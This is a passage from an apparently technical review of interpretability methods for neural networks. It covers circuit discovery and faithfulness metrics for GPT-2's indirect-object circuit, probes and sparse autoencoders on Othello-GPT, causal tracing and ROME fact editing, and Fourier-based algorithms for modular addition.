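ACDC is the best of the three in the first row and close to chance in the last two. The negative heads partly explain its poor results with the logit difference. Removing them raises the score, so a search that maximises the score removes them.

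The scores also depend on a reference circuit that Conmy and colleagues had to construct in part. Wang and colleagues had drawn arrows between classes of heads. To turn these into a list of connections, Conmy and colleagues joined every head in one class to every head in the next and added all the connections to MLP layers, 1,041 in total. Some of these connections probably do nothing, and a search that correctly leaves them out gets a lower score.

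### Faster searches and the limits of overlap

ACDC needs a separate run of the model for each connection. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced these runs with an estimate from gradients. If a connection carries a on the task sentence and a′ on the three-name sentence, and L is the quantity of interest, then

effect of the patch ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂L/∂a

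Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for every connection at once. The estimate treats the model as linear between the two inputs, but it still recovered the hand-traced circuits better than the earlier methods, on average across the tasks tested.

But a circuit can contain the right components and still not work. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), the smallest circuit from this method that contained at least 90% of the hand-traced components for the indirect-object task had a faithfulness of 0%. On subject-verb agreement, a circuit from the same method overlapped heavily with one from activation patching but performed far worse, probably because it lacked a single connection from the input to the first MLP layer. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes a later variant that integrates the gradients to make the circuits more faithful.

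ACDC's nine heads do not independently confirm the hand analysis. Both methods patch in activations from the same kind of three-name sentence, so a flaw in those sentences would distort both results. Arthur Conmy also worked on both studies. The match does show that the original choice of these nine heads did not depend on idiosyncratic judgement, since a fixed rule selects them too.

AI agents that do interpretability research raise a new version of this problem. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) quotes an answer in which GPT-5 describes the circuit, its classes of heads and the published work, though it wrongly credits that work to Anthropic. An agent built on such a model could report the right heads because descriptions of them were in its training data.

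### One circuit, several faithfulness scores

On Conmy and colleagues' sentences, their version of the hand-traced circuit had a logit difference of 3.24, compared with 4.11 for the full model. The circuit therefore recovered 79% of the model's logit difference, while Wang and colleagues had reported 87%. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) showed that the way researchers run the test can produce much larger gaps than this.

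Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of connections at particular positions in the sentence, but they tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead, the scores rose substantially. With connections at the specified positions, which is closest to what Wang and colleagues claimed, the median score was well above 100%, meaning the circuit favoured the correct name by more than the full model did. Ablating at every position lowered the scores, as did resampling, which replaces an activation with its value from a single three-name sentence rather than with an average. Some combinations of these choices gave scores below 0%, meaning the circuit favoured the wrong name.

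The score also depends on whether averaging comes before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the full model's. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two sentences, and the circuit has 3 and 2. Averaging first, as Wang and colleagues did, gives 100%. Dividing first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. On the real data, dividing first also gave substantially higher scores, and a few sentences had scores in the tens of thousands of percent. The original 87% therefore averages over sentences on which the circuit often does much better or much worse than the model.

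Miller and colleagues looked at seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same procedure. They argue that these differences matter because the choice of ablation partly determines what the circuit has to explain. Setting a head's output to zero removes all the information in it, including that a name should come next. Replacing the output with an average over three-name sentences keeps that information and removes only the identity of the name. A circuit that passes the second test may therefore fail the first without either result being wrong.

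Miller and colleagues demonstrated this on a tiny transformer whose weights came from a compiler, so its algorithm was known in advance. One of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens. Zeroing that connection destroys the positions, so a circuit defined by zeroing must include it. Patching it from another input changes nothing, because the positions are the same there, so a circuit defined by patching can omit it. Conmy and colleagues had searched by patching but judged the results against the circuit defined by zeroing. When Miller and colleagues used the circuit defined by patching instead, ACDC and adapted versions of the two older methods all recovered it perfectly. The search methods' apparent errors had come from a mismatch between the two definitions.

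### Patching a single direction

Researchers can also patch one direction in a layer and leave the rest of the activation alone. If a and b are the activations on two sentences and v is a vector of length 1, patching from the first sentence into the second gives

b + (v·a − v·b)v

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that patching along v can change the output as expected even if the network never uses v to carry the concept. Their argument works in two dimensions. Suppose the first coordinate of a layer tracks the concept, but nothing later in the network uses it. The second coordinate can change the output, but it is zero on both sentences. Let the layer's activations on the two sentences be a = (1, 0) and b = (−1, 0), and let v = (1, 1)/√2. Then v·a − v·b = √2, so the patch adds √2 v to b and turns it into (0, 1). The second coordinate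 is now 1, so the output changes.

A linear probe along v would also tell the two sentences apart perfectly. The probe and the patch would then agree in suggesting that the network represents the concept along v. Replacing the whole activation gives (1, 0), which leaves the output unchanged and exposes the problem.

Many directions in an MLP layer's hidden activations have no effect on the layer's output. In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer has 3,072 hidden units but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activations have no effect on later computation. Makelov and colleagues searched one such layer with distributed alignment search, which uses gradient descent to find a direction that produces a desired effect when patched. They found a direction that seemed to encode the positions of the names, although Wang and colleagues' analysis implied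 that the layer contributes almost nothing to the task. They also found a direction for the same information in the residual stream, and further experiments on how the model uses that direction supported the finding. They do not reject patching directions altogether, but they want more evidence than a successful patch.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, defend the method, which Geiger had helped to develop. They argue that Makelov and colleagues define an illusion too broadly, because even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet the definition. If so, finding an unread part and a dormant part in a direction is not enough to discredit it. They also argue that the illusions found in practice are artefacts of how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions, though they credit the examples with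 moving the field forward.

Neither objection affects the algebra. The disagreement is about what to conclude when a patch works on one direction but the layer as a whole seems to do nothing. The layer may have two directions that carry the concept and normally cancel out, in which case the patch has revealed something real. Makelov and colleagues thought this implausible because their results suggest that almost every MLP layer between two communicating components would need such a pair. Their view seems right as a default, so the burden of proof is on whoever claims to have found a variable. Wu and colleagues' first objection still means that each case needs its own evidence, because the definition alone isn't enough to tell good directions from bad ones.

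### Testing the circuit against random ones

A percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how well other circuits would score. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the usual requirements into statistical tests. Three of them describe an ideal circuit:

- Equivalence: the circuit should outscore the full model on about half of the inputs, with anything from 40% to 60% allowed.
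- Independence: once the circuit has been knocked out, the performance of what remains should be statistically independent of the full model's performance.
- Minimality: removing any connection should matter more than removing one from a random path that the researchers have added to the circuit.

Two circuits in compiled transformers passed all three tests. An induction circuit in a two-layer model passed independence and minimality, and a circuit for completing Python documentation in another small model passed only minimality. The indirect-object circuit failed all three tests, as did a circuit in GPT-2 small for choosing a year later than a given one.

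Passing the equivalence and independence tests means only that they did not detect a fault, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the tests would miss one. The equivalence test fails a circuit that is slightly worse than the model on every sentence, but it can pass one that scores far too high on half of the sentences and far too low on the other half.

The indirect-object circuit did much better when compared with random circuits. It was significantly more faithful than those containing 90% of the model's connections, and knocking it out did significantly more damage than knocking out a random circuit of the same size. Oddly, knocking it out also did more damage than knocking out the entire model when the replacement values came from an altered sentence, but not when they were zero. Shi and colleagues concluded that knockout damage alone is not enough to judge a circuit.

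Shi and colleagues could also remove about 20% of the circuit's connections with little effect on its faithfulness. Wang and colleagues had found that every head in the circuit contributes at least 1% of the logit difference in some setting. These findings may be compatible, because Wang and colleagues tested heads, while Shi and colleagues tested connections, using Conmy and colleagues' setup. If many of the 1,041 connections in that setup's reconstruction of the circuit were never needed, every head can matter even though a fifth of the connections do not.

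### When several explanations pass

All these tests check whether a proposed circuit is good enough. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues asked whether only one explanation can be good enough. They trained very small networks on logical functions such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. One network, with two hidden layers of three units each, was small enough that they could list and check every possible circuit.

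Méloux and colleagues used two strategies to explain how a network computes XOR. In the first, they looked for a part of the network that reproduces the full network's output, then interpreted its units as logic gates. Many different parts reproduced XOR perfectly, and a single part often had several valid interpretations. In the second, they started with an algorithm and looked for units that behave like its variables when patched. XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both", for instance, or as "A without B, or B without A". They tried only two candidate algorithms and found perfect matches for both in the same network, each in more than one place. These explanations are incompatible because they give different accounts of the same computation at the same level of detail.

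XOR has only four possible inputs on which an explanation could fail. A language model allows many more tests, but it also contains vastly more circuits, too many to list. The result means that even a perfect score would not rule out another indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small that scores equally well, though it does not show that such a circuit exists.

Agreement between two methods establishes less when they share a criterion. If two rival explanations both predict a perfect faithfulness score, observing that score does not favour either one (the likelihood ratio is 1). Observing it again with a second method that optimises faithfulness does not help, however different the search procedure is. The methods may still produce the same explanation, perhaps because both are set up to favour small circuits or use the same sentences, but those are the researchers' choices. Lin and Liu make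 a related point with the slogan "Validation is not identification". They audited ten papers, with one person doing the coding, and found that five, including Wang and colleagues', treated a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without stating the assumptions that would justify doing so.

Wang and colleagues ran a test that could separate rival explanations, because the explanations predicted different results. If the model finds the answer by detecting which name is repeated, repeating both names should make it less accurate. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John gives away the drink, and the model gave the wrong name a higher probability 23.4% of the time. When the extra sentence was about John, that happened 0.4% of the time. The result counts against any account in which repetition plays no part, and it does not depend on a choice of ablation.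 Wang and colleagues admitted that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing about the circuit. Their account of the circuit also does not cover the S-inhibition heads' attention to the second "Mary".

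## Othello boards and stored facts: probes and tracing against interventions, from 2022

Board games are easier to check than the indirect-object circuit, because the rules determine what is on every square after every move. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer only on lists of legal Othello moves, then looked for a representation of the board in its activations.

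Othello players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour several times in a game, but the list of moves doesn't record these changes.

The network, Othello-GPT, has eight layers and a 512-dimensional residual stream. Li and colleagues trained it on 20 million games of random legal moves, with each move represented by one token for the square played. Its top-rated move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To rule out memorisation, they trained another copy without any game that opens on square C5, which removes a quarter of the possible games. Its error rate on the full range of games was still 0.02%.

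### Nonlinear probes find the board

Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. At the best layer, linear probes were wrong on 20.4% of squares, not much better than the 26.7% on a network with random weights. A nonlinear probe, which has a small hidden layer between the activation and the answer, was wrong on only 1.7%. A flexible probe can sometimes work out an answer that the network never computed. The hidden layer alone doesn't explain the low error, though, because the nonlinear probe was still wrong on 25.4% of squares on the random network. Li and colleagues concluded that the network's representation of the board seems "nonlinear in an essential way".

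Li and colleagues then tested whether the network uses this representation. They picked a square, say one with a white disc, and adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the probe classified the disc as black. They repeated the adjustment at each layer from the fourth onwards, because later layers otherwise restore information about the original board. If the altered board has N legal moves, the network's N most likely moves should be exactly those. They counted every illegal move among these N moves, and every legal move missing from them, as an error.

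The adjustment reduced the average number of errors per board from 2.68 to 0.12. On 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, it reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. The second result is stronger because the network cannot have memorised what to do on those boards.

### "Mine" and "yours"

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, studied the same network and changed only the labels. Their probes classified each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it was ("mine") or the opponent ("yours").

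| Probe | Labels | Accuracy at the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

The labels matter so much because a disc can switch between "mine" and "yours" without changing color. Suppose Black opens by placing a disc on E3. On White's turn, that disc is "yours". None of White's replies can flip it, so on Black's next turn it is still black but is now "mine".

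Let s be the network's record of E3, with +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be +1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. A linear probe for black can only compute a weighted sum:

score = w·s + v·t + c

Suppose a linear probe for colour gives a disc on E3 the score c + ws + vt, where s is +1 if the disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if not, and t is +1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. A black disc scores c + w + v on Black's turn and c − w − v on White's. A white disc scores c − w + v and c + w − v. Both pairs average c, so no choice of weights can put both black scores above both white ones. A nonlinear probe can succeed because the colour depends on the product of s and t, which a hidden layer can compute. A linear probe for "mine" needs only s.

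This also explains the old linear probes' 75% accuracy. About 47% of squares are empty over a whole game, so a probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest would be right about 73.5% of the time. The old probes had therefore probably learned little except which squares were occupied. The linear probes in the original study reached 79.6% and may have learned something about colour as well.

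Nanda and colleagues also found a simpler way to intervene. To turn a disc from "yours" to "mine", they added the probe's "mine" direction for that square to the residual stream. This left 0.10 errors per board, compared with 0.12 for the gradient method. Erasing a disc by adding the "empty" direction left 0.02, compared with 0.11.

Both interventions worked, which shows that the board information affects the moves, as Li and colleagues claimed, but not which description of the board is better. Li and colleagues were wrong to infer from the failure of linear probes that the model had no simple linear representation of the board, because they had tried only one set of labels. Nanda and colleagues say their result adds to the earlier one and doesn't contradict it.

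The weights support the new account too. Once a square has been played it is never empty again, so the network can work out which squares are empty from the list of moves alone. Nanda and colleagues multiplied out the weights of the first layer's attention heads to find what each head writes when it attends to a given move, then compared this with the probe's "empty" direction for the same square. Using the best-matching head for each square, the cosine averaged −0.862 over the 60 squares. Chance cannot explain directions this close to opposite, even with eight heads to choose from. Some heads also attend only to every second move, which would help to separate one player's moves from the other's.

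The account fits the end of the game less well. From about move 30 on, the network often has the right legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the probes first read the whole board correctly. Changing the board representation still worked on these late positions, with 0.112 errors compared with 1.988 without the change. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has several circuits for finding legal moves, and that the simpler ones are enough once the board is nearly full.

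Later studies have confirmed the relabelling. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), linear probes for "mine" and "yours" rose from 90.8% accuracy in the first layer to 99.5% in the last, and they also worked on a single-layer Othello network. In *From States to Dynamics* (2026), Cao, Hindupur and Ba got about 99.4%. They also tried a tensor product probe, which has one vector for each square and one for each kind of content and is related to the formula Zhang and McCoy fitted to language models. It reached 99.2% with 58% as many parameters, so the 64 squares seem to share much of their structure.

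A probe can read the board from a network that does not always treat identical boards alike. Cao and colleagues describe 2024 experiments by Keyon Vafa and others on a version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games. That network could accept a move after one opening and reject it after another that led to the same board. When the experimenters replaced a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, most of the resulting games became invalid. The version trained on random games did not have these problems. Li and colleagues' earlier results also suggested problems with the championship network. The nonlinear probe's lowest error on it was 9.4%, and the network's top move was illegal 5.17% of the time.

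### Sparse autoencoders on the same squares

Researchers have to choose labels for a probe, and black and white turned out to be a poor choice. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need no labels, so they offer a check on that choice. For *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained more than 500 SAEs on Othello-GPT and more than 500 on a similar network that had learned chess from 16 million human games.

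They scored the SAEs on coverage and reconstruction. For coverage, they took each fact about the board, such as a white disc on E3, and found the latent with the highest F1 score for it. F1 combines how often the fact is true when the latent is active with how often the latent is active when the fact is true. For reconstruction, they labelled each latent with every board fact that was true at least 95% of the time when it was active, then rebuilt the board from the labels of all the active latents. The table gives the best scores for each method.

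| | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on a random network | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| SAE on the trained network | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Linear probe | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

An SAE can score well on reconstruction and badly on coverage if its latents stand for combinations of squares. Suppose a latent is active only when E3 is white and E4 is black. Its precision for white on E3 is 100%, but if it is active on only 35% of the boards where E3 is white, its F1 is 0.52. Several such latents together can cover nearly all of those boards. So the SAEs recovered most of the board but did not divide it square by square, as the probes do.

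Karvonen and colleagues also found that individual SAE latents typically track the board relative to the player to move. This agrees with Nanda and colleagues, and the SAEs were trained without those labels. The scores in the table are not evidence either way, because they come only from activations just before White's turn, when "mine" always means white.

They took the gap between SAEs and probes as a sign that SAEs miss some of the information in the network. SAEs may also be poorly suited to Othello. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) reports that in a smaller Othello network, with 128 dimensions, the number of latents active at once sometimes approached 128. It compares this with 10 to 20 active latents for a 512-dimensional layer in language models. A method that explains each activation with a few latents will struggle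 if the network tracks dozens of squares at once.

The coverage score may also be too low. According to Cao and colleagues, the published scoring code divides by 192 board facts but doesn't score the 64 about empty squares, so Othello coverage can't exceed 0.667, and 0.52 is 78% of that maximum. But Karvonen and colleagues report a coverage of 0.99 for the linear probe, which is above that maximum, so they must have scored the probe differently or calculated the published figures in another way. The 0.52 and the 0.99 therefore can't be safely compared. The probe also scores higher on reconstruction, which doesn't have this problem, though by much less.

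An SAE's design strongly affects how much of the board it recovers. Cao and colleagues compared eight types with similar numbers of active latents, and their reconstruction scores ranged from 0.464 to 0.938. They also used the SAEs to detect illegal moves without labels, by measuring how far the latents shift from one move to the next. They scored detection as the probability that an illegal move ranks as more suspicious than a legal one, so guessing gets 0.5. The best of the eight SAEs scored 0.75, compared with 0.68 for the original activations. A linear probe trained on labelled legal and illegal moves scored 0.94 on its own test games.

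### Tracing a fact to a layer

No rule specifies where a language model should store the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle. Researchers can look for the activations that carry the fact, or edit the weights at some layer and see whether the answer changes. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) did both in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*.

Their method for finding activations, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching with three runs. In the first, GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". In the second, random noise added to the vectors for "The Space Needle" makes the model lose the answer. The third has the same noise, but the researchers restore one activation from the first run:

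tracing effect = P(Seattle | noise, activation restored) − P(Seattle | noise)

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation at layer 15, on the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, the MLP layers had an effect of up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues proposed that middle MLP layers retrieve facts about a subject at the end of its name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

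They tested this with an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). The second weight matrix in an MLP layer, W, turns a vector of hidden activations k into an output v. ROME treats k as a key that stands for the subject and v as the stored facts about it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, it takes the key k\* for "Space Needle" and uses gradient descent to find an output v\* that makes the model answer "Paris". It then changes the matrix to

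W′ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Multiplying W′ by k\* gives the intended v\*. The matrix C records which keys are common in ordinary text, and using it keeps the change to other facts as small as possible. On a standard test of 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the required answer 99.8% of the time.

Tracing had pointed to the middle MLP layers, and editing a middle MLP layer changed the fact. The two methods seemed to agree.

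### Does tracing show where to edit?

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) checked this agreement one fact at a time, using 652 facts stored in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. Researchers usually edit such models in layers 4 to 9, but tracing placed many of the facts elsewhere, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

For each fact and layer, they measured what fraction of the lost probability came back when they restored the MLP activations in a window of five layers. They then used ROME to insert a false answer at each of nine layers, and scored each edit by how far it raised the probability of that answer:

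rewrite score = (P after − P before) / (1 − P before)

Hase and colleagues found a correlation of −0.13 between a fact's tracing effect and its rewrite score at layer 6, ROME's default for this model. At most layers the correlation was close to zero. It should have been positive if tracing shows where to edit, because the facts with the largest tracing effects at a layer would be the easiest to rewrite there. Across all the edits, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite score, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

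These figures make the ROME experiment look more decisive than it was. The average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. When nearly every edit succeeds, there is little variation to predict, and much of the 94.7% probably comes from the poor results at the last layer.

Hase and colleagues' further experiments largely answer this objection. They tried fine-tuning and MEMIT, a successor to ROME that spreads an edit over several layers. They also varied the task, for instance by erasing a true fact or strengthening it. Across these conditions, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, which left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

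Tracing results were most closely linked to editing success on a task designed to resemble tracing, in which the edit had to make the model give the right answer despite noise in the subject's name. With fine-tuning, tracing explained about 3% more of the variance in editing success, a small but statistically significant amount. Even on this task, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than choosing the layer by tracing.

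Hase and colleagues concluded that tracing and editing address different questions. The first is where information about a fact is as the model processes a prompt, and the second is where changing the weights would best alter the answer. They summed up their hypothesis as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

A toy example makes this plausible. Suppose five layers add to the residual stream and only the third adds information about the Space Needle, raising the logit of "Seattle" by 4. Tracing will identify the third layer. But if an edit makes any one of the five raise the logit of "Paris" by 6, the model will answer "Paris". Real layers also depend on the outputs of earlier layers, so Hase and colleagues found it surprising that edits work across such a wide range of layers.

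Part of the reason may be that ROME uses gradient descent to search for whatever output will produce the new answer, much as Makelov and colleagues searched an MLP layer for a direction with a desired effect. Success shows that the layer can influence the answer, but not that the fact was already stored there.

Suppose an edit has a 99% chance of working at a layer that stores the fact and a 96% chance at one that doesn't. The likelihood ratio from the start of the report is then 1.03, so a successful edit is almost no evidence about where the fact was stored. Hase and colleagues warn that the same could be true of many other studies that validate a location by editing it.

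Their result counts less against Meng and colleagues' account of how models recall facts. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store a given fact equally well. If so, one would not expect tracing to pick out the best of those layers. Hase and colleagues also accept that tracing has revealed something about where in a sentence recall happens. ROME works better on average at the last token of the subject's name, where tracing found the large effects, than at other tokens. But they note that this comparison also uses averages, and that a test on individual facts would be stronger.

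Researchers have continued to use tracing to choose where to edit. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) applied it to a toy model with two layers, found larger effects in the first MLP layer and edited that one. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applied tracing to a language model that isn't a transformer. It also ran ROME at different layers and on three kinds of weight matrix, and reported how well the edits worked on each. This directly measures where edits work best, without needing tracing to predict it.

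## Modular addition: agreed Fourier features, disputed algorithms, from 2023

Unlike the storage of facts, arithmetic on a circle has several known solutions, so researchers can compare a small network trained on it with each of them. The usual task is modular addition, written a + b mod p, where counting restarts at 0 on reaching p. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 8 + 6 = 2. A one-layer transformer can learn the task perfectly and is small enough for researchers to study all its weights.

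Since 2023, several groups have agreed that small networks trained on modular addition use Fourier features, which are sines and cosines of a number at a few fixed periods. The groups disagree about how the networks use these features to add. Researchers have since found Fourier features in pretrained language models too.

### Reading the algorithm from a one-layer transformer

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers mod 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The model has four attention heads and an MLP layer with 512 neurons. It memorised the training pairs quickly, but took about 10,000 passes through them to learn to add the other pairs. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

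In Nanda and colleagues' account, the network first places each number on a circle. Let k be a whole number, called the frequency, and let w = 360° × k/113. The embedding matrix, which turns each number into a vector, represents a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of the point at angle wa. The attention and MLP layers then compute the coordinates for the sum:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

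sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

The output weights combine these into a logit for each possible answer c:

cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc) = cos(w(a+b−c))

The logit reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. With only one frequency, the closest wrong answer scores 0.998, so the network adds the logits from several frequencies. This network used five (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the best wrong answer 2.59.

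The first evidence for this account came from the weights. A Fourier transform rewrites a list of values as a sum of waves. When Nanda and colleagues applied one to the embedding matrix, only six of the 56 possible frequencies were more than negligible, and later parts of the network made significant use of only five of those. They then multiplied the weights that lead from the neurons to the logits into a single matrix. Ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies, reproduced this matrix with a remainder of less than 0.55% of its size.

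The activations fitted the same account. Along each of the ten directions, cos(w(a+b)) or sin(w(a+b)) explained between 93% and 98% of the variance in the neurons' activations, and the sum of the five cosine formulas explained 95% of the variance in the logits. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a degree-2 polynomial in the sines and cosines of a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variance. Such a polynomial can include products like cos(wa)cos(wb). Replacing all 433 neurons with their polynomials raised the loss by only 3%.

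Nanda and colleagues also ablated frequencies in the logits. Removing any of the five made the loss much worse, and removing any other frequency did no harm. Keeping only the five reduced the loss by 70%. Keeping only the ten directions in the neurons' activations halved the loss, while removing them raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 of a network that gives all 113 answers equal probability.

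These methods could have disagreed, because a frequency can be prominent in the embeddings and still have little effect on the answer. The sixth frequency is an example, and the ablations would have exposed any others like it. Together, the results are strong evidence that the network computes with these five frequencies, but weaker evidence for the exact steps, because a different algorithm that combined the same frequencies into similar logits would pass most of the same tests.

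Andrey Gromov arrived at Fourier features from theory in *Grokking Modular Arithmetic* (2023). He constructed weights that solve the task in a network with one hidden layer whose neurons square their inputs. Each neuron uses one frequency, with a separate phase (a shift along the wave) for each number. Squaring cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + θ) produces the product of the two waves, which contains cos(w(a+b) + φ + θ). If the neuron's output weights follow cos(wc + φ + θ), adding many neurons with different phases leaves cos(w(a+b−c)), because the other terms cancel.

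Gromov's solution shows that Fourier features can solve the task without attention. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) object that he did not show that trained networks follow his formula. He showed only that each neuron's weights roughly follow a single frequency, a pattern that other algorithms would also produce.

### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named Nanda and colleagues' algorithm the "clock" and described a rival algorithm. The clock has to multiply the coordinates of one number by those of the other, which attention can do. To see what happens when attention can't do this, Zhong and colleagues trained two one-layer transformers on addition mod 59, one with ordinary attention and one with constant attention weights. Constant attention can only average the vectors for the two numbers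 before they reach the MLP layer.

Both networks placed the numbers on circles. The average of two points on a circle usually lies inside it. For a and b, this midpoint is

cos(w(a−b)/2) × (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, and the difference between the numbers determines how far along the line they are. A network can therefore find the answer by working out which line is nearest. The regions around these lines look like slices of pizza, which is why Zhong and colleagues called this the pizza algorithm. It needs absolute values where the clock needs products, and an MLP layer can compute absolute values easily. The two algorithms give these logits:

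clock: cos(w(a+b−c))

pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

In addition mod 12 with w = 30°, the numbers are arranged as on a clock face. For 8 + 6, the pizza algorithm's extra factor is |cos 30°| = 0.87, so the right answer, 2, gets a logit of 0.87 instead of 1. For 8 + 2, the factor is |cos 90°| = 0, because 8 and 2 are opposite each other and their midpoint is the centre of the circle. Every answer then gets a logit of 0, so this frequency can't distinguish the right answer from the others. With an odd modulus, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but the smallest factor mod 59 is only 0.027. The algorithm therefore needs several frequencies, so that a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is closer together on another.

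Zhong and colleagues used two metrics to tell the algorithms apart. One, gradient symmetricity, compares how a logit responds to small changes in the vectors for a and b. It is the cosine between the two gradients, averaged over many choices of a, b and c. In the pizza algorithm, the logits depend only on the sum of the vectors, so the gradients are identical and the cosine is 1. In the clock algorithm, the effect of changing a's vector depends on b's, so the gradients usually differ.

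Distance irrelevance measures how little the correct answer's logit depends on the difference between the two numbers being added. Zhong and colleagues took the standard deviation of this logit among pairs with the same difference, averaged it over all differences, and divided by the standard deviation among all pairs. A perfect pizza would score 0 because the difference would determine the logit. In their experiments, pizzas typically scored below 0.4 and clocks above it.

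| | Constant attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only the three main circles kept | 91.4% | 100% |

They also isolated one circle at a time in each network's embeddings. In the constant-attention network, accuracy then fell to zero at particular differences between the two numbers, as the pizza algorithm predicts. In the other network, accuracy did not depend on the difference. The pizza formula explained over 99% of the variance in the constant-attention network's logits for each circle, compared with about 75% for the clock formula.

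The gradient result is weak evidence about how the constant-attention network works, because averaging the vectors largely forces the gradients to be symmetric. The fit to the pizza formula is better evidence. The low symmetricity of the network with ordinary attention shows that it does more than add the two vectors, but not that it is a clock, since other algorithms could have asymmetric gradients too.

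Zhong and colleagues then trained networks that mixed constant and ordinary attention. As the share of ordinary attention rose, the metrics switched sharply from pizza to clock, and wider networks needed a larger share to switch. This result covers only networks whose embeddings formed circles by a strict criterion. About 34% of the one-layer transformers met this criterion, as did between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for future work to analyze in detail.

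### How the MLP layer doubles an angle

The midpoint in the pizza algorithm has the angle w(a+b)/2, which is half the angle the output needs, so the MLP layer has to double it. Zhong and colleagues had confirmed the doubling by running the layer on every input, but this didn't explain how the layer does it. Yip and colleagues explained it using the phases of the neurons.

Each neuron's input is mainly a wave at one frequency with some phase φ. Its output weights follow a wave with a phase of almost exactly 2φ. The phases of the different neurons are spread roughly evenly around the circle, so adding up the neurons approximates an integral over all phases:

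∫ ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)] × cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a+b−c))

Each neuron applies the ReLU function to its input, which replaces negative values with zero. The integral is the area under a curve, and each neuron contributes the area of one thin rectangle. In the network Yip and colleagues studied most closely, the sum over neurons came within 3% to 5% of the integral at each of the four main frequencies.

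They also proved upper limits on this error from the weights alone, without running the network on every pair of numbers. These limits were much looser, at 48% to 70%, but a limit below 100% shows that the explanation captures part of what the layer does. The pattern did not appear in every network. Of 151 networks, 100 had the same main frequency in every neuron's input and output weights, and in 78 of those 100 the output phases closely followed the doubled input phases at every main frequency.

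The logits of the main network were a puzzle. It had constant attention and should have been a pizza, but the clock formula explained 98% of the variance in its logits and the pizza formula only 86%. Yip and colleagues traced this to smaller waves in the neurons, usually at twice the main frequency. These add a term proportional to

−cos(w(a−b)) × cos(w(a+b−c))

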